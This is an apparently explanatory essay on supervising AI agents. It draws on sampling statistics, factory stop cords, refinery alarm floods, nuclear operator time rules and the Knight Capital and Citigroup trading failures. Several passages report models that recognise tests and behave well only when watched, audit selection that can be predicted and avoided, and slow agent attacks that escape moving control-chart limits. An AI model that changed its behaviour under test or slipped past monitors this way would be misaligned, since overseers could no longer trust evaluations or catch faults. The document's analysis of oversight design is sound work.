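Finding no faults in a sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because it only puts an upper limit on the fault rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random items are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no faults in 300 random items therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a rate of 1% or more would produce no faults in 300 items at most 5% of the time.

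Researchers now use this arithmetic to test AI systems. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computer networks, plans a few hundred runs per setting to show that damage occurs in fewer than 1% of them. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), robot skills had to complete at least 95 of 100 trials without a single safety abort, such as one triggered by the arm leaving its workspace. Twelve skills completed at least 95 trials, but five of them failed because of aborts. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing the zero-abort rule, and one that aborts 3% of the time has a 5% chance. The researchers reran the four skills closest to the pass mark on 300 further layouts. Two of the original verdicts held up, one was probably bad luck, and a pass-or-fail rule could not settle the fourth.

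Sampling is impractical for very rare faults. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet causes fewer than one disaster a day, a reviewer would have to read about 1,040,000 random actions and find no disasters. That is as many actions as the fleet takes in three full days, and reading them at one a minute, around the clock, would take two years.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates where this limit falls for safety tests that try to provoke harmful answers. She works out how much a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should lower the odds that the harm rate is a given value rather than half that value. For a rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts halve those odds. For a rate of 0.1%, a clean result on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, lowers them by only 23%. For rates below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve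 them.

Kaur's solution is to use sharper tests. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Matching that would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. But someone has to think of the attack first, so this method covers only the dangers that people have imagined.

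### Toyota's line stop

Toyota shortened the detection delay. The company grew out of a loom business, and Sakichi Toyoda's automatic loom stopped by itself when a thread broke, so one weaver could look after many looms without watching each one. Toyota calls this principle *jidoka* and also applies it to people on its assembly lines. Jason Bloomberg, in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), defines it as giving workers the power to stop production the moment they spot a defect.

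A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord beside the line, which lights a signal and summons the team leader. The line stops only if the leader can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the station, so a pull causes little disruption unless the fault is serious. Workers would hesitate to use a cord that halted the factory and drew blame every time. Managers also need to see the cord used regularly, because a lack of pulls could mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody is looking.

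Letting workers stop the line when they recognise a fault greatly reduces the number of faulty products. If the worker at the second station of Ford's 1915 chassis line had been able to do this, there would have been one or two faulty chassis instead of about forty.

The stop cord works because a worker is already handling every car. No person handles each action of a fleet of agents that takes four actions a second, so a better model is Toyoda's loom, which stopped itself when a thread broke. An employer can have an agent stop when its refunds pass a daily total or when several commands fail in a row, much as stock exchanges halt trading automatically. But many of an agent's mistakes are harder for a machine to detect than a broken thread, such as a refund to the wrong customer, which looks like any other refund.

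Someone also has to respond when a machine stops. If each of the twenty agents stopped once an hour and needed three minutes of help, the calls would fill one person's hour, and by the queueing formula the wait would grow without limit. Bloomberg would let anyone in an organisation halt an automated process without fear of blame. He doubts this is enough, because the business wants its automation to run faster and will put pressure on whatever slows it down. He gives no data, though Toyota shows that a manufacturer can accept frequent interruptions if it believes they save money later.

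### Where sampling fails for agents

A random 1% sample misses any single action 99 times in 100. If an agent deletes the customer database once, the review will almost certainly not include the deletion, and would come too late to prevent it anyway. A harmful action has to occur 69 times before the sample has an even chance of containing one, and 299 times before the chance reaches 95%. Sampling suits faults that are frequent and do little harm each time. For other faults, an organisation needs prior approval or an automatic limit.

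Copies of one model tend to fail together, so a sample of their past work can't be used to predict the next shared failure. A random sample still represents the batch it came from, however the faults arose. Suppose twenty copies work perfectly on 49 days out of 50, and on the fiftieth a confusing instruction makes every action wrong. The average fault rate is 2%, but 300 clean items on Monday give no indication of whether Tuesday will be the bad day. Sampling does detect the failure quickly once it happens, because the first action a reviewer reads that day will be wrong.

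Random sampling also assumes that inspection doesn't change the thing inspected. That holds for a relay, but AI models are increasingly able to recognise tests and change their behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that standard evaluations recently failed to tell production models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, only about 30 of 300 clean tests count as evidence, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 10% on its fault rate instead of 1%.

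Sampling real work after the fact is more reliable. If the reviewer draws the sample from the records after the agent has acted, the agent cannot predict which records a person will read. It could still misbehave so rarely that a sample would probably miss it, or in ways that the records don't show.

All this depends on choosing items at random, which agents do badly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random. In the main test, each model handled 1,008 requests with ordinary random identifiers. Three of the models picked four, two and none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol picked nine, close to the target, but it chose them by their identifiers. In a repeat with new requests, it picked 17, all from the 18 whose identifiers fell in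 the lowest 1% of the range. Anyone who knew the rule and could choose an identifier could avoid review, and a manager who checked only the audit rate would not notice.

The models did worse when told not to use the identifier or any other field, because they then picked nothing. But when the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. An organisation can avoid the problem by having ordinary software draw the sample instead of an agent.

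### Audits in practice

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, at most 0.0001% of all activity. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI ran its monitor on tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts and went to staff, and many of these were deliberate tests. None raised the highest alert. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own.

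Choosing by flags is sensible when serious faults are rare, because a random 50 transcripts would almost never include one. But people who read only flagged transcripts can learn only how often the monitor raises a false alarm, not how often it misses a fault. OpenAI's comparison with staff reports helps a little, though it covers only what employees happened to notice. A random sample of unflagged work would also help. Finding no faults in 50 unflagged transcripts a week for a year would put the rate of missed faults below about 0.12%. Anthropic's figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so the monitor could still miss as many as 60,000 to 120,000 faults a week. To measure rarer misses, a company would have to plant faults and count how many the monitor finds.

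Random audits exist on a smaller scale. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a team of agents that find studies of human-AI collaboration, judge whether they qualify and extract their results. Another agent rechecks 30 random papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions based on the full text, and it found no wrong figures among the extracted results. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to 10% of papers. An auditor built on the same model as the agents it checks may also share their mistakes. The researchers had also checked samples of 30 themselves, but they regard this as a sanity check, not a formal study.

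*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether staff understand the AI research they are responsible for. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and the staff responsible explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If they can't, work on it and any release that depends on it stop until they can. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The audit works like a stop cord that an outsider can pull. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield know of no published scheme at a leading developer that requires staff to show this understanding before work can continue.

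Small samples are enough because the audits are meant to detect widespread failure. If staff could not explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits would find at least one case 99% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to pick important work instead. This is a reasonable use of auditors' time, but the share that fails would then not be an estimate for the whole company.

### Control charts for agents

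A control chart needs a stable normal rate, and agents that learn from their surroundings may not have one. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* on a simulated group of five agents that asked one another questions and remembered the replies. The right answers to ten of the fifty questions changed over time. At each step, the researchers reduced the group's answers to one number that tracked shifts in the group's overall behaviour, and plotted it on a Shewhart chart.

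When its limits were fixed from an early stretch of the run, the chart raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only keeping up with the changing answers. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps removed most false alarms. From step 400, one agent was then made to give a planted reply in place of real answers, up to three-quarters of the time. The chart signalled clearly when the agent switched over ten steps. When the switch took 800 steps, the limits shifted with it and the chart mostly stayed quiet, while the other agents' answers grew steadily less accurate. In a hundred repetitions, which used a simple stand-in for the language model, the most tolerant chart could barely distinguish the slow switch from no attack at all.

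Helm and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that enough hostile agents acting slowly enough can always escape moving limits of this kind. Once the whole window of recent data comes from after a shift, the shifted behavior counts as normal. A CUSUM chart has the same weakness if its baseline also moves. Helm and colleagues suggest running both types together, since an attack schedule that evades one may not evade the other. They also conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all honest learning and catch every slow attack.

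*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring after release as the classical task of detecting a change quickly with few false alarms. It lists several things that can drift besides the model, including its tools and the rules for what it refuses. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies a CUSUM chart within a single agent's run. A small program trained on healthy runs predicts each next step, and the chart adds up the prediction errors to detect slow drift, in which no single step looks surprising.

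These monitors all detect unusual behaviour, so they can raise an alarm when agents have learned legitimate new behaviour. Shewhart's original chart counted faults against a fixed standard, and paying a refund to the wrong customer is a fault whatever the agents have learned. A fault chart can therefore keep its limits fixed, and a slow rise in faults will eventually cross them. But a person has to spend a minute judging each sampled action, whereas a behaviour monitor runs without a reviewer.

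## Automatic control and alarms in refineries and power stations

A control chart can show that a process has changed, but a person still has to find the cause and fix it. In a refinery, hundreds of temperatures, pressures and liquid levels drift constantly. No crew could correct them all by hand, so machines make most of the corrections through *feedback loops*. Each loop measures a quantity, compares it with the value the operator wants (the *set point*), adjusts the process to reduce the difference, and measures again.

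James Watt added such a loop to his steam engines in 1788. The engine turned a spindle with two metal balls hanging from it. If the engine sped up, the balls swung outward and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. If it slowed down, the balls dropped and the valve opened. This device, called a governor, was inherently inaccurate. An engine with a heavier load needed a wider valve opening, and the balls held the valve wider only if they hung lower, so the engine had to run slightly slower than its owner wanted.

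The three-term controller, which most plants now use, removes this error. Nicolas Minorsky, an engineer who had watched helmsmen steer ships, published the mathematics in 1922. In words and in symbols, the rule is:

valve setting = usual setting + response to present error + response to accumulated error + response to the error's rate of change

u = u₀ + Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the error, the set point minus the measurement. Engineers choose the constants Kp, Ki and Kd, which set the strength of each response.

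Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and a set point of 2 metres. Users draw off 1 cubic metre a minute, and the inlet valve lets in the same amount. Then the users start drawing 1.2 cubic metres a minute, and the level begins to fall by 2 centimetres a minute. With only the first response and a Kp of 2, the valve lets in an extra 0.02 cubic metres a minute for each centimetre of shortfall. The level settles 10 centimetres low, where inflow matches outflow. This is the same error as in Watt's governor. The second response grows as long as any shortfall remains. When it is added with a Ki of 0.1, the level is at most 7.4 centimetres low, after ten minutes, and returns to within a centimetre of the set point after 45. The third response acts on the speed of the fall, before much error has built up. But it also reacts to ripples on the surface, so engineers often leave it out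 for tanks.

### From valves to exceptions

Before automatic controllers, operators walked around the plant, read gauges and turned valves. With controllers, an operator sits at a console, chooses set points for many control loops, and steps in when a loop can't hold its set point. The operator therefore has little to do until something goes wrong, when the workload rises sharply.

An article on a steam system in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes what happens if a control loop fails to bring a quantity back into its normal range. The quantity first crosses a threshold that sets off an alarm, so that a person can act. A second threshold sets off a *trip*, an automatic shutdown. The unsafe state lies beyond the second threshold.

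Each alarm is an escalation that uses some of the operator's capacity for review. On old control panels, every alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, which kept the number down. Adding an alarm in software costs almost nothing. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) notes in a presentation that plants now have many more alarms and often use them for routine notices as well as abnormal conditions.

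### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of July 24, 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. At 1:23 that afternoon, about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and repairs cost about £48 million. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated.

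The storm had interrupted the flow through the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The liquid level in one of its columns, the debutaniser, dropped, and the outlet valve closed, as it should. When the flow returned, the valve stayed shut, but the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Liquid kept entering the column and couldn't leave, so the column vented repeatedly into the flare system, which burns off excess gas.

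A drum in the flare system catches liquid before it reaches the flame. The refinery had modified the drum's pumps without assessing the consequences, and removing a large volume of liquid quickly now required someone to set up the pumping by hand. Nobody did so in time, so the drum overfilled and liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe, which broke.

In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received about 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Their screens showed individual parts of the process, but none gave an overview or compared the liquid entering the debutaniser with the liquid leaving it. That comparison would have shown that the column was filling up. The operators treated the symptoms, such as high pressure, and tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. They missed the closed valve and did not realise how much liquid was reaching the flare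 drum.

The fault developed over several hours, so the operators had time to shut the unit down, but the alarms and displays did not help them see that they should. HSE recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms easy to tell apart from the rest, limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and provide displays of the whole process. It also recommended that companies train operators to work out for themselves whether material is building up, to cope with stress, and to know when to shut down. It added that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

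### How many alarms a person can handle

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, put numbers on the first of these problems in its guide EEMUA 191. It published the guide in 1999 and released a fourth edition in late 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation, ISA, issued its own standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on both for a set of targets:

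| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, normal running | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, during an upset | 10 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |

An *alarm flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. If the two operators at Milford Haven had divided the alarms equally, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the target for an upset.

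The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the normal rate by assuming that an operator takes ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. If every alarm took that long, the operator would have no slack, and alarms arriving at random would pile up as cases do for a fully loaded reviewer. The target is workable only if many alarms take less than ten minutes. The upset target is more demanding, and Chemical Engineering describes ten alarms in ten minutes as manageable only for short periods.

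One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, but thousands a day are common in the chemical industry, according to the same magazine. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms tenfold. A smaller excess can also be harmful. The oil and gas safety group HPOG describes an Australian gas plant where operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day, two to three times the target, and routinely ignored them. Explosions there in September 1998 killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, investigators counted 8,500 alarms from a 12-hour shift during one incident at the plant.

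Plants rank alarms so operators know which to deal with first. The usual target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At 144 alarms a day, about seven would be high priority. If the high-priority share is much larger, the IChemE Safety Centre concludes that either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities wrongly.

Plants also *suppress* alarms, hiding them from the operator while the condition behind them persists. HSE's *Control systems* lists several methods. When a tank's "very high" alarm sounds, software can hide the now-redundant "high" alarm. It can also silence alarms from equipment that is out of service, or hide less important alarms during a flood. If an alarm switches on and off as a level hovers around the limit, engineers can set a *deadband*, so that the alarm clears only once the level has dropped well below the limit. Operators can also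 *shelve* a nuisance alarm, ideally with a timer that brings it back. HSE wants controls to ensure that suppressed alarms return when they matter again, since an operator may forget a shelved alarm.

### Counting on a person only if there is time

Ranking and suppression help an operator find the right alarm, but they do not slow down the fault. Designers of nuclear plants therefore rely on a person only if that person would have enough time to respond. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that for faults that need a response in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and no human action should be necessary. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance also gives 30 minutes as an example for control-room actions, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

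Under ONR's rule, the 30 minutes start when the operator receives an indication of the problem. Suppose this happens one minute after the fault, the response takes five minutes, and the safety system must start by minute 40. The designer assumes that the operator begins at minute 31 and finishes at minute 36, so the plan is acceptable. If the response took 12 minutes, the operator would finish too late, at minute 43, and the designer would have to automate the response or change the plant. If analysis shows that detecting the fault, diagnosing it and planning a response would take longer than 30 minutes, the designer has to use the longer time.

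ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes is not based on a systematic study of how long operators need. It is a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes right after something goes wrong, when many alarms sound and they don't yet understand the situation. Operators may act sooner or start a safety system themselves, but the design should prevent them from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly to a continuing fault.

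The rule also allows exceptions, such as crediting a crane driver with reacting in much less than 30 minutes. The driver is already controlling the load, can easily recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane. The time a person needs therefore depends heavily on how much they have to work out.

The American counterpart is the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1984 edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set minimum response times that designers had to allow before they could rely on an operator. If a plant couldn't allow that much time, designers had to automate the action or change the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, describes these criteria as simple rules for preliminary design, with conservative margins. The current edition, American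 Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants calculate, validate and track the time such actions take.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* recounts how the commission began considering in 1978 whether to require plants to automate more. Its 1982 analysis assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 early in an emergency and once in 1,000 later, when they are under less stress. It estimated that new criteria would cost $72 million, and that its ratio of benefit to cost could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction. In 2000 the commission closed the matter without new requirements because plants had improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures. That decision may have been right, but better training helps only when operators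 have some time to use it.

### Independent automatic shutdown

Refineries and chemical plants apply the same idea without a single fixed period. In its guidance on control systems, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. The safety consultancy exida, in *Saved by the Bell* (2009), accepts the one-in-ten figure only for a trained operator who watches the process constantly, has ample indications of the danger and has more than 20 minutes to shut down. The Petro Solutions, another consultancy, gives a typical minimum of 10 to 15 minutes for a response from the control room in *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*.

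The most detailed rules cover fuel tanks. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot north of London overflowed after its gauge failed, and the vapour exploded. A group of regulators and companies then wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which requires tanks to have empty space above the normal fill level. An alarm sounds if fuel rises partway into this space, and a separate device triggers a shutdown if it rises further. The distance between these levels depends on how fast the tank fills and how long the response takes.

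Suppose the level in a tank rises by 2 centimetres a minute, and an operator needs 20 minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, reach the valve and close it. The alarm must then sound at least 40 centimetres below the level that triggers the automatic shutdown. If the automatic system takes two minutes to stop the flow, its trigger can be as little as 4 centimetres below the top. If the tank filled ten times as fast, these distances would grow to 4 metres and 40 centimetres. As filling gets faster, relying on an operator soon leaves too much of the tank unused.

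The standards recommend walking through the task with operators to find the minimum time it takes, then adding an allowance for uncertainty and hesitation. They note that an operator may hesitate to stop an operation for fear of later criticism. They also consider it unlikely that an operator can be part of an overfill system that must fail less than once in a hundred demands.

The shutdown system should preferably be automatic, and physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. If an operator's response fails one time in ten and a shutdown system fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a thousand demands. But if both rely on a gauge that fails once in fifty demands, they fail together at least once in fifty. The separate system must also still work after years without use. The tank at Buncefield had a separate switch that should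 have stopped the flow, but it wasn't working. The standards therefore require regular tests.

In 30 minutes, the twenty agents introduced earlier take 7,200 actions. An employer can count on a person to stop a slow build-up, such as spending that will pass its budget tomorrow, but needs an automatic limit or stop mechanism for an agent that is deleting files. An independent limit on refunds should use the payment system's records instead of the agent's account of what it has paid, and the agent should not be able to change the limit. If the staff member who receives escalated cases also needs ten minutes for each one, the alarm target allows six cases an hour, or one in every 2,400 actions.

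Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, proposes a similar scheme for AI agents in factories. An agent carries out familiar, low-risk actions on its own, waits briefly for confirmation of moderately risky ones, and holds high-risk or unfamiliar ones until a person has reviewed them. Panigrahi, whose company sells software to manufacturers, wants the people who run the process to set the thresholds, because suppliers and IT departments don't know the consequences of a missed or false alarm on a particular line. He offers no test of the scheme. It also depends on waiting being safe, which is less often true in a chemical plant than in an office because a chemical reaction continues while the operator decides.

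### Lost skill, faulty sensors and unclear goals

Operators who rarely run a plant by hand get worse at it, as Bainbridge also argued, yet they have to take over when the automation fails. European nuclear regulators therefore require operators to practise any early emergency actions regularly in a full simulator. ONR remains cautious about the most severe accidents, because operators know them only from exercises and limited simulations. An office that hands its work to agents would need similar practice, such as having staff do some of the cases themselves.

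Faulty sensors are a more direct threat, because a feedback loop responds to the sensor's reading even when it is wrong. In the tank described earlier, suppose the gauge sticks at 1.9 metres while the true level is 2 metres and users are drawing off 1 cubic metre a minute. The controller keeps letting in extra liquid to correct a shortfall that doesn't exist. If the tank is 3 metres tall, it overflows after 29 minutes, while the screen still shows a level slightly below the set point. A false reading also misled operators at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, before an explosion that killed 15 people. Process Engineering's *'Raising the bar' for safety* reports that an instrument showed less than nine feet of liquid, and falling, in a tower where the level was rising towards 158 feet. A high-level alarm had also failed. Investigators called for automatic controls to prevent overfilling,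 but those controls also need reliable measurements.

Automatic shutdowns can also do damage. Closing a valve too quickly can cause a dangerous pressure surge in the pipeline behind it. In the refinery that PTQ describes, a loss of steam could trigger a cascade of other shutdowns. The fuel storage standards allow alternatives at existing tanks if an automatic system would create more serious risks elsewhere. Stopping an agent is usually less dangerous, though an agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database could leave the records split between two systems.

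The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with office agents is that a tank has a correct level, which an engineer can specify and an instrument can measure. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, points out that an automated factory makes standardised things, while knowledge work involves constant choices about what to make and which trade-offs are reasonable. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at RISE, describes an experiment in which several agents spent two weeks building a large software product. They got stuck in loops when every step had to pass full validation, and succeeded only when they could save imperfect code and fix it later. This is one anecdote, and fixing mistakes later works better for drafts that nobody is using yet than for emails to customers.

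The objection applies more to feedback control than to automatic shutdown. A controller needs the right level for the tank, but a shutdown system needs only the highest safe level. An employer who can't define a good reply to a complaint can still forbid an agent to email more than fifty customers an hour or to delete any records. Such limits reduce the damage from a runaway agent, but they don't catch wrong advice in a polite reply or a refund to the wrong customer.

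## Electronic trading and the Knight Capital failure

A refinery operator may have twenty minutes to respond to an alarm, but trading software can act many times a second. On August 1, 2012, a software fault at the American stockbroker Knight Capital caused about 1,500 unwanted trades a second for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

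### The eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if someone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

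In July 2012 Knight prepared new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages from July 27, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now started the new program on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

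The installation took several days, so a colleague had time to do this check by comparing the eight servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

Knight had another chance to find the fault on the morning itself. At about 8:01, as SMARS handled orders for trading before the market opened, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

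### Forty-five minutes

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders that morning and kept sending child orders for each one, however many shares Knight had already traded. This produced about 4 million trades, an average of some 19,000 per parent order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back.

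As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew evenly, they passed that limit in under a second, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, depended on a person watching it. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the viewer had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it did that morning. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

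Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They had no guidance on when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, they undid the latest change, which is often a sensible remedy, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. As a result, incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. An automatic halt after one minute would have prevented nearly all of the loss. If the losses accrued evenly, it would have saved about $450 million. The losses probably accelerated, because heavy buying pushes up the price that the buyer pays. If prices move in proportion to the position and later return to where they were, the loss grows with the square of the position, and the first minute would have cost 1/45² of the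 total, or about $230,000.

Knight's exposure came far more from the time taken to stop the router than from the delay in detecting the problem. Unlike Wiener's operator, who didn't know when to use the off switch, Knight's managers could see within moments of the opening that something was badly wrong, but nobody stopped the router for 45 minutes.

### Limits before the order leaves

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate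 another order.

Either control could have contained Power Peg. A firm-wide capital limit would have blocked further orders once the unwanted positions reached it. A duplicate check that compared orders leaving the router with those entering it could have shown that thousands of child orders were going out for parent orders Knight had already filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this to SMARS.

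Knight did have limits, including one that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price. That limit could not catch a stream of orders at ordinary prices. It also didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 parent orders.

The rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he didn't notice. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, all believing that Knight complied. The reviews behind these certificates mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

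Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on a Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

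The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) specifies controls in more detail. A firm that trades by algorithm must cap the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends to an exchange. It must also have a *throttle*, which disables a trading strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on. Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds, and both the trader and someone independent of the trader must watch for them. The regulation also addresses Knight's original mistake by requiring a person chosen by senior management to review any significant change to live trading systems before the firm makes it.

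The regulation's best-known requirement is *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, calls this essential. To use it selectively, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, however, and a manually operated kill function takes effect only when someone decides to use it.

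The difference matters at Knight's speed. If an employee had needed two minutes to notice the problem, decide it was serious and disconnect the router, Knight would have lost about $20 million at its average rate of loss. A throttle set to trip after 10,000 trades would have stopped the router in about seven seconds, with a loss of just over $1 million. Even an alert that arrived within the permitted five seconds would have come after about 7,400 trades.

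The firm has to set the throttle's limit as carefully as the limits on a control chart, because if ordinary busy mornings trip the throttle, staff will keep switching the strategy back on without looking for a fault.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had many of these controls in London on May 2, 2022, and they stopped most of a huge mistaken order. Two British regulators fined the bank's London trading company in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in markets, fined it £27.8 million (*Final Notice*, 2024), and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined it £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

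A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked the order's value on the screen. A data feed was down, and the software had used −1 in place of the missing price. It multiplied this by 58 million units and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

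At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the full list filled 40 screens. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings reported *hard blocks*, limits that a trader cannot override, and the other 646 reported *soft blocks*, which a trader can. The box had one button to cancel the whole basket and another to override the soft warnings. The trader chose to override. Software developers face a related problem when a coding agent keeps asking for permission, but here one click dismissed hundreds of warnings.

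One soft block should have warned that the basket was worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing data, it displayed only a message that the total value could not be found. A final confirmation box showed that what remained of the basket after the hard blocks was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders:

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
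|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks when the trader entered them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. That was 24 times as much as intended but only 0.3% of the basket. Automatic controls did much to limit the sales, as did the execution program, which divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. Bainbridge had considered slowing a computer down so that its operator could follow it. Here the program slowed the selling to avoid disturbing prices, but this also gave the trader time to find the mistake.

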